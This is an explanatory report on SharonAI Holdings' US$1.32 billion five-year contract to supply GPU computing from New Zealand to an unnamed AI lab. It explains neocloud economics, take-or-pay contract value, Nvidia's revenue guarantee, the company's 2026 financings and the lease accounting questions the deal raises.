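# Sharon AI's $1.32 billion agreement to supply AI computing from New Zealand

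## What was agreed, and the terms needed to follow it

On 16 July 2026 SharonAI Holdings, a Nasdaq-listed Australian company that does business as Sharon AI, announced a contract to supply computing from New Zealand. It identified the customer only as a "global AI Lab", meaning a company that researches and builds AI models. Sharon AI valued the contract at US$1.32 billion over five years and expects revenue from it to start across the first two quarters of 2027. The machines will be its first in New Zealand.

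Sharon AI acquires computers fitted with AI chips, installs them in other companies' data centres and sells the use of them over the network. *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026) describes the same arrangement in both Australia and New Zealand. Some headlines blurred this, including ServerNews' *SharonAI сдаст мощности своего ИИ ЦОД Новой Зеландии за $1,32 млрд* (2026), which says the company will rent out the capacity of its own AI data centre. Its source, Converge Digest's *Sharon AI Lands US$1.32 Billion Contract for New Zealand AI Factory* (2026), correctly calls the deal a cloud computing services agreement. Unlike rent on a building, which pays for space and power, the US$1.32 billion also has to cover the chips, which Sharon AI expects to stay useful for only about six years.

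A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips, usually in large blocks on long contracts. The term distinguishes these companies from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing of every kind.

### GPUs and clusters

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw computer graphics, which means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training and running an AI model requires the same kind of work on a far larger scale, and a general-purpose processor is much slower at it. Sharon AI's recent contracts mostly involve two Nvidia products, the B300 and the GB300. Both use the same generation of GPU, and the GB300 adds Nvidia's own general-purpose processor.

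A large model does not fit on one GPU, so a lab splits the work across hundreds or thousands of them. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Labs therefore use a cluster, a group of GPUs wired together with networking and storage so that they can work on one job. Cisco (2026) announced one with Sharon AI in February, with 1,024 Nvidia GPUs in Cisco servers, connected by Cisco equipment. According to SharonAI's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025 to the US securities regulator, the company first installs a cluster's network at its final size and then adds the GPUs. Nvidia and Sharon AI call a data centre hall filled with such clusters an "AI factory", a term used in most of Sharon AI's announcements.

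### Who supplies what, and who pays

Five kinds of firm are involved in getting from a chip design to a finished AI model. The examples below come from Sharon AI's existing business, mostly in Australia.

| Firm | Example | What it supplies | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | GPUs, and reference designs for wiring them into clusters | Server builders, who pass the cost on |
| Server builder | Lenovo, Cisco | Finished servers and networking equipment | The neocloud, directly or through an installer |
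| Data centre landlord | NEXTDC | Space, electricity, cooling and security | The neocloud, monthly |
| Neocloud | Sharon AI | Working clusters, with software and support | The AI lab |
| AI lab | The unnamed customer | AI models and services | Its own customers and investors |

World Wide Technology, an American contractor, buys, tests and installs the equipment for Sharon AI across the Asia-Pacific region, and VAST Data provides the storage system.

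A neocloud rents space, power and cooling for its own machines in a landlord's data centre, an arrangement called colocation. Sharon AI's main landlord is NEXTDC, an Australian operator, and two smaller ones, DigiCo and GreenSquareDC, also host it in Australia. Neither the landlord nor the site in New Zealand had been named when the deal became public, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ*. Colocation spares the neocloud the cost of a building and the years it takes to put one up, but commits it to a fixed bill. Sharon AI states in its accounts that NEXTDC sets the monthly fees by the kilowatts under contract, so these fees stay the same whether the machines are busy or idle.

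The lab never owns the GPUs. Sharon AI buys some outright and reports holding others, along with networking equipment, under finance leases, generally of three to five years. In a finance lease, another company buys the equipment and keeps legal title, while the user pays in instalments and records the equipment in its own accounts much as if it had bought it. Sharon AI agreed to acquire 125 servers holding 1,000 GPUs through a financing programme run by Lenovo, which also builds servers.

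The neocloud bears the risk of how much the chips will be worth when the contract ends. It can then renew with the same customer, find another, or rent out the machines by the hour. According to the annual report, a second long contract may bring in less because the chips will be older.

Nvidia makes the GPUs, owns shares in Sharon AI and refers customers to the neoclouds in its partner programme. In June 2026 it also guaranteed Sharon AI a minimum income on up to 40,000 GPUs in Australia, under an agreement separate from the New Zealand one. In Sean's reading of the whole arrangement, Nvidia, the landlords and the lenders get their money first and Sharon AI earns last. That fits the order of payments, since the hardware bill is due on delivery and the customer's monthly payments begin only after the cluster works.

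### Megawatts, secured and contracted

Data centre companies state size in megawatts (MW), the electrical power a site can supply at any one moment. They use power rather than floor area because a hall full of GPUs usually reaches its power and cooling limits before it runs out of room. In its annual report, Sharon AI set aside 2 MW for a cluster of 1,000 B200s, an earlier Nvidia GPU. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so that is 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At the same rate, 10 MW would support about 5,000 GPUs. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio varies with the chip and the building.

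Sharon AI reports two totals in megawatts. Secured capacity is the data centre power it has arranged to use, and contracted capacity is the part of that power it has already sold to customers. When it announced the New Zealand deal, it had 132 MW secured and 116 MW contracted, which left 16 MW to sell. On the August earnings call (SharonAI, 2026), chief executive James Manning said secured capacity had risen to 212 MW, after a new agreement for 80 MW in Australia, and contracted capacity to 120 MW.

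Neither total measures how much capacity is already running. Manning described the 212 MW as capacity for deployment by the end of 2027, and a megawatt can be both secured and contracted before any machines are installed in the data hall.

### Why AI labs rent from neoclouds

Some well-funded labs use Sharon AI even though they could buy their own GPUs or rent everything from a hyperscaler. Manning attributes this to scarcity. He told investors that Nvidia cannot make enough GPUs and that the hyperscalers take much of what it does make. Data centres with a power connection are also hard to find, because electricity grids are short of capacity and approvals are slow. A neocloud with a place in Nvidia's queue and a data centre hall under contract can offer both the chips and the powered space. Sharon AI is one of three Nvidia cloud partners operating in Australia, and the company says this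 gives it easier access to new chips and lets it see Nvidia's supply forecast 12 to 18 months ahead.

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have the same problem. Sharon AI's annual report lists them among the customers the company is seeking, as buyers of very large blocks of GPU capacity for their own cloud services. If they also want to rent GPUs, a lab has good reason to look for other suppliers.

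Speed is part of the attraction, since a new data centre takes years. In the typical contract Manning described, the hardware arrives three to four months after signing, installation takes another two to four weeks, and the customer is paying for a working cluster from the fifth month. The New Zealand contract is slower, with revenue due to start roughly six months to a year after the announcement.

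Prices in 2026 support the claim of scarcity. In August Sharon AI signed a five-year contract for B300s at more than US$4 per GPU-hour (one GPU reserved for one hour), a price that Manning called a record for the company. A chip's rental price would normally fall as it ages, so a record price for the B300, which came out in 2025, suggests that buyers are short of alternatives. Manning also said that prospective customers wanted terms of three to five years, and that some asked whether taking 5,000 GPUs now would guarantee them another 5,000 or 10,000 in the next building. Bacudo (2026), in *Sharon AI lifts contract value to USD $8.8 billion*, also reported that companies building AI services were committing several years ahead to avoid shortages of computing and data centre space.

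Most of this is a seller's account of its own market, given to investors, so it may be biased. The signed contracts are better evidence because they commit customers to spending money. Sharon AI also argues that governments and regulated industries want their data kept in the country. That may well be true of a bank or a health service in the region, but it is less obvious why a global AI lab would care.

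Renting from a neocloud also exposes the lab to the risk of relying on a much smaller supplier than Amazon or Microsoft. Sharon AI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was US$1.9 million. A customer counting on it for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing will want protection against late or faulty delivery, which helps explain how the contracts handle payment.

### What a contract's value measures

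Most of Sharon AI's large contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Manning said the company receives the same money whether the customer runs the machines 100% or 40% of the time. The alternative is on-demand rental, in which customers pay for the hours they use and can leave when they like. Lenders prefer take-or-pay because they can forecast the income. It also suits a neocloud that owes its landlord a fixed monthly fee. The income still depends on the customer's ability to pay for five years, and take-or-pay does not help a neocloud that fails to deliver a working cluster.

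Take-or-pay terms allow a company to announce a figure such as US$1.32 billion before it has installed anything. The figure is total contract value, an estimate of what the customer has committed to spend over the whole term. As Bacudo notes, Sharon AI distinguishes this from revenue under accounting rules. The same quarterly report showed US$1.9 million of revenue and about US$8.8 billion of total contract value.

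An invented contract with round numbers shows how the measures differ. On 1 September a lab signs a five-year take-or-pay agreement worth US$600 million and prepays 10% of it. (Sharon AI aims for prepayments of 10% to 20%.) The neocloud orders the hardware and has it running by the end of December. On 1 January the lab confirms that the cluster has passed its tests, a step called customer acceptance, and billing starts at US$10 million a month. The prepayment covers US$1 million of each bill, so the lab transfers US$9 million a month.

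| US$ million | New contract value | Revenue | Cash from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December | 600 | 0 | 60 |
| First year of service | 0 | 120 | 108 |
| Each of the next four years | 0 | 120 | 108 |
| Whole contract | 600 | 600 | 600 |

In its first four months, the neocloud can truthfully announce a US$600 million contract while reporting no revenue from it and having US$60 million in the bank. If the tests go badly and the lab accepts the cluster three months late, revenue in the first calendar year falls from US$120 million to US$90 million, but the contract value stays at US$600 million as long as the five years run from acceptance.

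The table does not include the neocloud's spending. Suppose the hardware costs US$300 million, payable on delivery in December. The prepayment covers US$60 million, so the neocloud has to find the other US$240 million before the first monthly payment arrives.

The neocloud may have to raise more. Manning presented the prepayment as the money that lets Sharon AI place its orders, but some customers' cash is not available at that stage. In a statement carried by the share-trading platform Webull, the company said that acceptance of a cluster under a US$950 million contract would release cash security from escrow, an account that a neutral third party controls. Sean reports that Sharon AI's customer deposits, about US$0.8 billion by November 2026, typically stay in escrow until the customer accepts each cluster. Until then, the company cannot use them to pay suppliers, though they may reassure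 lenders. If the US$60 million in the example were in escrow, the neocloud would have to raise the full US$300 million from shareholders and lenders, and carry that funding until the lab accepted the cluster.

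## From small GPU renter to billion-dollar contracts, 2024 to June 2026

Sharon AI was a very small company at the start of 2026, with 2025 revenue of about US$1.57 million. In April 2026 it had roughly 2 MW of equipment connected. By the end of June it had signed contracts worth about US$7 billion in total and raised about US$2.2 billion, mostly to pay for hardware.

### Storage, Texas land and a Nasdaq listing

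Sharon AI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in February 2024. Much of what is known about its first months comes from Bleecker Street Research's *SharonAI (SHAZ)* (2026). Bleecker Street is a short seller, a firm that profits if the shares fall, so it had reason to pick out what looked bad, but it drew heavily on the company's own filings. Within about four months, Sharon AI had bought two Australian companies from three insiders, James Manning, Nicholas Hughes-Jones and Andrew Leece. One, Distributed Storage Solutions, supplied disk space to Filecoin, a network that pays storage owners in cryptocurrency. Sharon AI valued it at US$25 million and paid in its own shares, at a price it set itself. Nine months earlier, Vertua, a company Manning ran, had valued its stake in the business at zero in its accounts. In June 2025, Sharon AI decided to leave Filecoin and concentrate on GPUs.

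Sharon AI became a certified Nvidia Cloud Partner in December 2024, according to its results for 2025 (Sharon AI, 2026). It passed the tests on older Nvidia GPUs. Bleecker Street points out that the certificate brings no investment and no automatic priority for chips. Sharon AI's annual report for 2025 wrongly called Nvidia a strategic shareholder. On 13 April 2026 the company corrected this in a filing to the US securities regulator, the SEC, and said that Nvidia held none of its shares.

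In January 2025 the company also moved into property development, forming a joint venture called Texas Critical Data Centers with the American company New Era Energy & Digital. The venture bought more than 438 acres, completed the engineering design and signed a non-binding letter of intent with a hyperscaler, according to Barchart's (2026) summary of the May 2026 earnings call. Sharon AI sold its half to New Era in January 2026. It first put the price at US$70 million, then at US$74 million after New Era paid off a promissory note early in cash and shares, according to BriefGlance's *Sharon AI Secures $74M from Texas Data Center Sale, Ahead of Schedule*.

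A campus would have tied up money that the company needed for chips. In May Manning put the capital cost of a deployment at about US$39 million per megawatt, under a model that already relied on other companies' buildings. At that rate the proceeds from Texas would equip slightly less than 2 MW. Land and construction would have cost extra and earned nothing until the first hall opened. On SharonAI's August earnings call Manning said renting halls is less risky than building on undeveloped land. He has not ruled out another project like Texas, since a profitable sale raises cash without issuing new shares, but he no longer considers development part of the core business.

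Manning, until then chairman, took over from Wolf Schubert as chief executive on 23 January 2026, around the time of the sale. Schubert stayed on to run the US side and said in a Sharon AI statement that the Texas exit was a logical point for the handover.

Manning had founded Mawson Infrastructure, a listed bitcoin-mining company, and led it until May 2023. Like GPU rental, bitcoin mining requires ordering thousands of machines and finding power for them. Bleecker Street says that Manning repeatedly set ambitious capacity targets at Mawson, and that the company had reached less than two-thirds of its targets for early 2023 when he stepped down. Mawson has since sued him, alleging that he directed about A$11.5 million to a shipping company without disclosing his interest in it. The missed targets are more relevant to Sharon AI than the lawsuit is, because its contracts depend on delivery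 dates.

In December 2025 Sharon AI merged with a SPAC, a shell company created to take another business public, and its shares then traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges. In February 2026 it moved to Nasdaq and sold US$125 million of new shares, according to Sharon AI (2026), with Lucid Capital Markets as the only bank managing the sale. Two American investment firms, Oaktree Capital Management and Two Seas Capital, led the purchase. The three insiders kept control through a special class of shares which, by Bleecker Street's count, gave them about 65% of the votes but only 1% of the economic interest.

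### ESDS and the US$950 million contract

The first billion-dollar contract came on 1 April 2026. ESDS Software Solutions, an Indian cloud company, agreed to pay US$1.25 billion over five years for a cluster of Nvidia B300s in Australia, with an option to extend for two years, according to Sharon AI. The sum was several times Sharon AI's market value, and the shares rose by almost 24% that day. Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal*, citing the company's filings, reported that the cluster would have about 8,200 GPUs and 17.8 petabytes of storage in an existing NEXTDC data centre, with delivery by 16 September. ESDS also had to provide US$140 million of bank security, such as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its client does not.

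Bleecker Street concluded that the contract "cannot perform" and doubts that ESDS can afford the payments or the bank security. It compared the contract with ESDS's accounts for the year to March 2025 and found that the average payment of US$250 million a year is more than six times ESDS's annual revenue of US$39.9 million, and that the bank security is twice its total assets. ESDS also markets itself to Indian banks and government bodies by promising to keep their data in India, so many of its existing customers could not use machines in Australia.

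The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it does not quite prove the conclusion, because ESDS might be reselling the cluster to a much richer customer whose accounts would matter more than its own. Sharon AI mentioned no such customer when it announced the deal. Compass Point, a broker, called ESDS a high-quality counterparty, but US$37.90 of its US$50 share price target came from this one contract. Lucid also published a US$50 target, on the same day that a filing registered about US$16.7 million of shares for sale by Lucid's head of capital markets. If ESDS stopped paying, the US$140 million would cover less than seven months of payments.

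In May Sharon AI announced a second large contract, worth about US$950 million over five years, with a customer it described only as a global technology company with a major presence in Asia-Pacific. The machines were to go into several NEXTDC data centres in Australia. Sharon AI (2026) expected revenue from them to begin in two stages, by the end of the third and fourth quarters. On the May call Manning said this contract was take-or-pay and that total contract value now exceeded US$2.2 billion. He also forecast that at the end of 2026 revenue would be running at an annual rate of at least US$470 million. The two contracts account for nearly all of that, at US$250 million and US$190 million a year.

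The company was also adding data centre space. It had secured 50 MW from NEXTDC in late 2025, and as of May it expected to have 100 MW in total by early 2027. Manning told analysts that some of the latest 30 MW was in New Zealand, two months before the company announced a customer there.

Both contracts required hardware well before they produced income. The ESDS cluster needed about 15 MW, according to Bleecker Street, and would cost around US$585 million at US$39 million per megawatt. Sharon AI had ended 2025 with US$71 million in cash. Adding the proceeds of the listing and the Texas sale gives US$270 million, before any spending. The company had also announced funding facilities of up to US$200 million from the investment firm Digital Alpha, in return for a share of revenue, and up to US$500 million from USD.AI, a lending scheme that raises money by issuing crypto tokens. Bleecker Street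 found that USD.AI had about US$284 million available but had approved US$1.2 billion of loans for three borrowers.

On 26 April Sharon AI agreed to borrow US$350 million from a group of more conventional lenders led by Oaktree. Bleecker Street reports that the loan was conditional on a binding customer contract for at least 4,068 GPUs at the Sydney S6 project. The loan had still not closed in mid-May, after the US$950 million contract became public, so that contract may well have met the condition.

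### How the Nvidia guarantee works

In June Sharon AI signed its largest agreement, with its own chip supplier. The six-year deal covers 72 MW in Australia and up to 40,000 GB300s, and is worth up to US$4.88 billion. Sharon AI said the machines would serve startups, enterprises and university researchers.

Such customers may have cash but seldom want to commit for five years, and that makes it hard to borrow against their contracts. In the arrangement, Nvidia promises Sharon AI an income that both companies hope it will never have to pay. It works in this order:

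1. Sharon AI acquires the GPUs, and Nvidia earns its normal revenue from the sale.
2. Nvidia commits to pay for the capacity for six years at prices the two companies agree in advance. If Sharon AI installs all 40,000 GPUs, these payments average US$817 million a year, or about US$2.33 per GPU-hour.
3. Sharon AI looks for other customers, who can rent for shorter periods.
4. If a customer pays more than the guaranteed price, Sharon AI keeps the guaranteed part in full and shares the excess with Nvidia.
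5. If no customer comes forward, Nvidia rents the unsold GPUs at the guaranteed price.

Sharon AI and Firmus, a neocloud with a similar agreement for a site in Indonesia, both confirmed the last step to reporters, according to a press article that Parekh quotes in *AI*.

The exact split of the excess between Nvidia and Sharon AI is not public. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) give an illustration in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They assume a first-year guarantee of US$3.68 per GPU-hour, a market price of US$6.75 for a one-year rental and a 40% share of the excess for Nvidia.

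| US$ per GPU-hour | GPU rented to a customer | GPU left unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 6.75 | 0 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 3.68 |
| Nvidia's share of the excess | 1.23 | 0 |
| Neocloud keeps | 5.52 | 3.68 |

So the neocloud gives up US$1.23 an hour when business is good, and in return it has a known income when business is bad.

A bank that finances GPUs for five or six years worries most that rents will collapse before the borrower has repaid it, and a one-year contract with a startup doesn't cover the fourth year. With the guarantee, the bank can check whether the loan could still be repaid if Nvidia were the only tenant. The bank is then relying largely on Nvidia, which has an AA credit rating, although Sharon AI still has to build and run the cluster properly.

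According to Nishball and colleagues, banks divide the cash the cluster would generate at the guaranteed prices by the interest and principal due in the same period. They want a result of at least 1.3, so a cluster that generates US$130 million in a year can support US$100 million of loan payments. This usually allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. Outside backing also lowers the interest rate. CoreWeave, a much larger American neocloud, borrowed at 5.9% for a project that Meta stood behind, while its unsecured five-year bonds yield about 10%.

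At Manning's figure of US$39 million per megawatt, the full 72 MW would cost about US$2.8 billion. Loans on the usual terms would cover US$2.0 billion to US$2.2 billion, and Sharon AI would have to find the remaining US$600 million to US$800 million elsewhere. This is a rough estimate, because the US$39 million is a company-wide average and includes costs that a bank might not finance.

Shareholders get much less protection than lenders. Nishball and colleagues calculate that if Nvidia ended up renting everything, a typical neocloud could still repay its loans but would earn a return of about zero. In their model, a neocloud that rents on one-year terms earns 25.4% a year with the guarantee and 40.7% without it. The higher figure assumes that the neocloud could borrow the money without the guarantee, which a company of Sharon AI's size probably could not. SemiAnalysis sells data and advice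 to lenders in this market, so it gains if such loans become common, but its example still shows the drawbacks clearly.

The guarantee also makes up most of Sharon AI's published totals for June. The company described 102 MW of its 132 MW as contracted to end customers, but 72 MW of that was the Nvidia project. Nvidia would use those machines only if others did not, and in August Manning said he still expected to find outside customers. Excluding the guarantee, Sharon AI had 30 MW under contract and about US$2.2 billion of contract value.

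### Is Nvidia creating its own demand?

The obvious objection is that Nvidia is underwriting demand for its own product. It earns money when it sells the GPUs, but if Sharon AI then cannot rent them out, Nvidia has to spend some of that money renting back chips it may not need. Part of the demand in its sales figures will then have been its own. A glut of computing would push down rents for every neocloud at once, so Nvidia might have to pay out on many guarantees just as its sales of new chips fell.

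Nvidia's shares fell on 1 July, the day the company presented the arrangement as a new business model, with Sharon AI and Firmus among the first participants. Jander (2026), in *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, links the fall to doubts about demand and to Nvidia's habit of investing in companies that buy or rent its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the worries about circular deals "ridiculous". Also on 1 July, Bloomberg reported that Meta, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, was setting up a business to sell computing, so the guarantees may explain only part of the fall. The guarantees were not entirely new. Nvidia has reportedly had an agreement with CoreWeave since 2023 to pay up to US$6.3 billion through 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

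The dispute grew in August over a far larger guarantee for an OpenAI data centre. The investor Michael Burry called it a warning sign of circular financing, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) also referred to concerns about artificial demand.

Nvidia argues that there is enough demand but not enough credit. It says young AI companies could not get financing for computing even when they offered long commitments. Prices in mid-2026 give this some support. Nishball and colleagues put a six-year fixed contract for GB300s at about US$4.00 per GPU-hour, so rents would have to fall by roughly 40% to reach Sharon AI's average guaranteed price. But six years is a long time for a chip, and a fall of that size would be quite ordinary by the later years.

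Manning told investors in August that some commentators had misunderstood the agreement. He said that the guaranteed price is a floor, that he expects to rent out a significant portion of the GPUs above it, and that Nvidia's share of the excess gives it a reason to help find customers who pay well. Sharon AI could therefore earn more than US$4.88 billion. His explanation does not really answer the objection about circular demand, because Nvidia still bears the cost if the customers fail to appear. The number of GPUs that outside customers rent above the floor would be better evidence, but none of the 40,000 were due to be running by June.

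### The 2026 financings

Manning said in August that Sharon AI had raised about US$2.2 billion since December 2025. The amounts the company announced add up to almost exactly that, excluding the facilities from USD.AI and Digital Alpha.

| Date | What the company sold | US$ million | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Convertible notes | about 100 | Digital Alpha among the buyers |
| February 2026 | Shares | 125 | Sold with the Nasdaq listing |
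| April 2026 | Convertible notes due 2031 | 350 | 6% interest |
| June 2026 | Shares and pre-funded warrants | about 900 | US$68.73 per share |
| June 2026 | Convertible notes due 2032 | 700 | 4.75% interest |

The June financing followed soon after the Nvidia agreement, and Sharon AI said it would use the US$1.6 billion to support that project and its wider expansion. The two main investors were Oaktree, which had already led the April notes, and a fund called Situational Awareness.

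A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. For the June notes, that price is about US$99.66, 45% above what investors paid for ordinary shares in the same financing. A lender with US$1,000 of notes can exchange them for about ten shares. If the share price reaches US$150, those shares are worth about US$1,500 and the lender will want to convert. At US$60, they are worth about US$600, so the lender would rather collect the interest and get the US$1,000 back in June 2032.

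Because of that possible gain, lenders accept less interest. Sharon AI pays 4.75%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Full conversion at the initial price would create about seven million new shares, reducing existing shareholders' stakes. If nobody converts, the company has to repay US$700 million in cash. Until then the April and June notes together cost about US$54 million a year in interest, a large amount for a company that still had very little revenue. The share price has also swung widely, falling from US$85.55 on 30 June to US$49.79 on 7 August, about half the conversion price.

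In June Sharon AI sold 6,374,823 pre-funded warrants at US$68.7299 each, for a total of about US$438 million. The buyer of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the full price of a share upfront, but receives the share and its vote only after paying the last US$0.0001 to exercise the warrant. Investors often buy these warrants when they want to invest more than a limit on share ownership would allow.

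### The 19.9% stake

Situational Awareness LP seems to have bought all of those warrants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for an essay forecasting the course of AI, leads the fund. In late June it disclosed its stake on a Schedule 13G, a form that large shareholders file with the SEC. According to Benzinga's *SharonAI Stock Soars After Former OpenAI Researcher's Fund Increases Stake To 19.9%* (2026), the filing listed 1,696,127 shares and warrants for 6,374,823 more, the same number Sharon AI had issued. But the fund reported a total of only 5,404,540 shares, or 19.9% of the company.

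The shares and warrants add up to 8,070,950, which is more than the total on the form. The form counts only shares that the holder could obtain within 60 days, and pre-funded warrants often can't be exercised if that would take the holder above a certain percentage of the company. This probably explains the difference. With a limit near 19.9%, the fund would have counted only about 3.7 million of its warrants. If so, it owned roughly 7% of the issued shares in June, could go up to 19.9% at short notice, and had already paid for a larger stake than that.

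SEC records suggest that the fund's holding is large but don't confirm the exact percentage. BamSEC's *SharonAI Holdings Inc* (2026), an index of the company's filings, shows that the fund was reporting transactions as an insider by early August. An outside investor normally has to file such reports only when it holds more than 10%. The entries cover shares and pre-funded warrants and carry the code for exercising a warrant or option, so the fund had apparently begun turning its warrants into shares.

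Even at 19.9%, the fund would have far fewer votes than Manning, Hughes-Jones and Leece, whose special shares carried about 65% of the vote before the June financing. The three agreed not to sell their shares before 31 March 2027 as a condition of the April notes.

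## July 2026: the contract and how it turns into revenue

Sharon AI announced the New Zealand contract on Thursday 16 July 2026, in a release of three sentences and a quotation from Manning. It filed a Form 8-K the same morning, which US-listed companies must do within four business days of an event that matters to investors. MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock (SHAZ) 10K Form* (2026) lists the filing at 7:17 a.m., before the market opened.

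In the release, Sharon AI called the deal a "cloud computing service agreement" and gave its total value but not the payment terms. Those terms matter because a company can value a contract by guessing how much the customer will use. On 6 August, Manning told investors on Sharon AI's earnings call that the agreement was take-or-pay. He also gave the only technical detail so far, a requirement for 10 petabytes of storage per 1,000 GPUs, compared with 3 in the usual design.

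In the release, everything about delivery, including the start of revenue, is only an expectation. The generic legal warning underneath mentions the use of proceeds, although the company was not raising money that day.

Mitchell compared the updated company totals in the release with the June figures and found that contracted capacity had risen by 14 MW and planned GPUs by at least 7,000, but Sharon AI has not said how much of either is for New Zealand. Secured capacity stayed at 132 MW, so the company had probably arranged the New Zealand hall before it announced the customer. This fits Manning's remark in May that some of the company's newest capacity was there.

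### What Sharon AI has not disclosed

Two of the company's other large contracts came with much more detail.

| | New Zealand AI lab | ESDS | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | US$1.32 billion | US$1.25 billion | Up to US$4.88 billion |
| Term | 5 years | 5 years, with an option for 2 more | 6 years |
| Customer's name | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Location | New Zealand | A NEXTDC data centre in Australia | Melbourne |
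| GPUs | Not disclosed | About 8,200 B300s | Up to 40,000 GB300s |
| Power | Not disclosed | About 15 MW, by Bleecker Street's estimate | 72 MW |
| Planned start | First and second quarters of 2027 | 16 September 2026 | First half of 2027 |

For the US$950 million contract in May, Sharon AI named the landlord but not the customer. In July it named neither. The lab or the landlord may have asked for confidentiality, or Sharon AI may not have wanted to let competitors know where it had found space.

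Even the number of buildings is unclear. The Tech Capital's *Sharon AI secures $1.32 billion deal for New Zealand AI factory* reports that the equipment will go into data centres, plural. Sharon AI used the phrase "data center infrastructure", and in August Manning referred to "our first New Zealand facility".

The undisclosed financial terms matter more to an investor than the address. Sharon AI has not published the size of any prepayment, the security behind the lab's later payments or the compensation it would owe for late delivery. It also has not said when the five-year term begins. If the term starts at customer acceptance, a delay would only postpone the income, but if the start and end dates are fixed, Sharon AI would lose the income for each month of delay.

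The lab may have committed to less than US$1.32 billion if the contract lets it leave early. As a hypothetical example, if it could leave after three years by paying a fee equal to six months' charges, and payments were level at US$264 million a year, it would have committed to three years of payments plus a US$132 million fee, or US$924 million in total. The contract could still bring in US$1.32 billion, but about US$400 million of that would depend on the lab choosing to stay. Manning's use of "take-or-pay" makes such an easy exit less likely but doesn't rule it out. Most contracts of this kind also let the customer leave if the supplier fails badly enough.

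### Ten petabytes per 1,000 GPUs

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, roughly the disk space of a thousand ordinary laptops. AI labs store training data near their GPUs, along with checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model that let training resume after a fault. Labs that work with video need far more space than those that work only with text. Sharon AI has not said why this customer wants so much storage.

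By comparison, the ESDS cluster has 17.8 petabytes for about 8,200 GPUs, or 2.2 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs, which is a little below the usual design. At the New Zealand ratio, it would need 82 petabytes.

The extra storage affects the building as well as the cost. Manning said that storage equipment is traditionally air-cooled, and that Sharon AI now has to fit more of it beside what he called "our GB environment". Nvidia's GB300 systems use liquid cooling, so the hall needs both kinds of cooling. Storage also draws power that could otherwise run GPUs. The phrase "our GB environment" suggests that the lab is getting GB300s, though Manning was talking about storage in general by then and did not name the model.

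Sharon AI had recently expanded its agreement with its storage supplier, VAST Data, to 600 petabytes, which it said was enough for up to 100,000 GPUs. That averages 6 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs, twice the usual design. If every customer wanted 10 petabytes per 1,000 GPUs, the 600 petabytes would serve only 60,000 GPUs, fewer than the company plans to have running by mid-2027.

Manning sees an advantage in storing this much data because it makes customers less likely to leave when a contract ends. At the New Zealand ratio of storage to GPUs, a cluster of 5,000 GPUs would come with 50 petabytes. If the storage were full, copying it to another provider over a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days at full speed. The customer would also have to rebuild and retest its software on the new system, and might wait months for the new hardware.

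These costs probably wouldn't stop a well-run lab from moving. It knows the contract's end date five years ahead, so it can start copying its data early and delete what it no longer needs. By then its GPUs will be old, and it may want newer ones enough to move. Manning says Sharon AI could supply the newer chips too, because of its place in Nvidia's queue.

### Is the contract a lease?

Some press coverage described the agreement as a cloud contract. Gliddon (2026), in *Sharon AI signs billion-dollar cloud agreement*, converted its value to A$1.88 billion. The headline from the Chinese business news service 界面新闻, *Sharon AI签署13.2亿美元AI云计算合同，总签约GPU部署规模升至6.2万块* (2026), also calls it an AI cloud computing contract and puts Sharon AI's contracted GPUs at 62,000. That total includes up to 40,000 backed only by Nvidia's guarantee.

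Other headlines, in Converge Digest and The Tech Capital, presented the deal as one for a New Zealand "AI factory", which a reader new to the term could easily mistake for a new plant. The Russian headline at ServerNews was the most misleading. It described the data centre as Sharon AI's own, and it could be read as saying that New Zealand is the tenant, because "of New Zealand" and "to New Zealand" are the same words in Russian. The article itself correctly describes AI cloud services for an unnamed lab.

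Sharon AI rents the space it uses to supply its customers, and Sean writes that it holds its halls on multi-year leases. In its annual report, however, Sharon AI describes its arrangement with NEXTDC as service orders for "data center whitespace and power capacity" and lists the commitment separately from its leases. The lease note in its accounts covers only GPUs and related computer and networking equipment, on which it owed about US$5.0 million at the end of 2025. Even the NEXTDC contract might therefore not count as a lease in accounting terms.

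The lab's purchase is less like an ordinary lease, because Sharon AI has to keep the machines running and replace the ones that break. A company that only leased servers would normally have to do most of that itself.

US accounting rules can still treat a contract as a lease even if it is called a service contract. Under the leasing standard, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. This definition has two tests.

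- **Identified asset.** The contract must depend on particular equipment, named or implied, that the supplier has no real right to swap for something else. Such a right counts only if the supplier could use it in practice throughout the term and would gain by doing so. Replacing faulty parts doesn't count.
- **Control.** The customer must get nearly all the economic benefit of the equipment while the contract lasts, and must decide how and for what purpose to use it.

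A cluster that one lab reserves in full for five years could well pass both tests. The lab would choose every job the GPUs run, and nobody else would use them. Sharon AI could argue that it has promised only a quantity of computing and may supply it from any machines it chooses. That argument would be convincing for a customer who rents a few GPUs out of thousands, but it is less convincing here because Sharon AI has no other cluster in New Zealand and would have to move petabytes of the lab's data along with the work.

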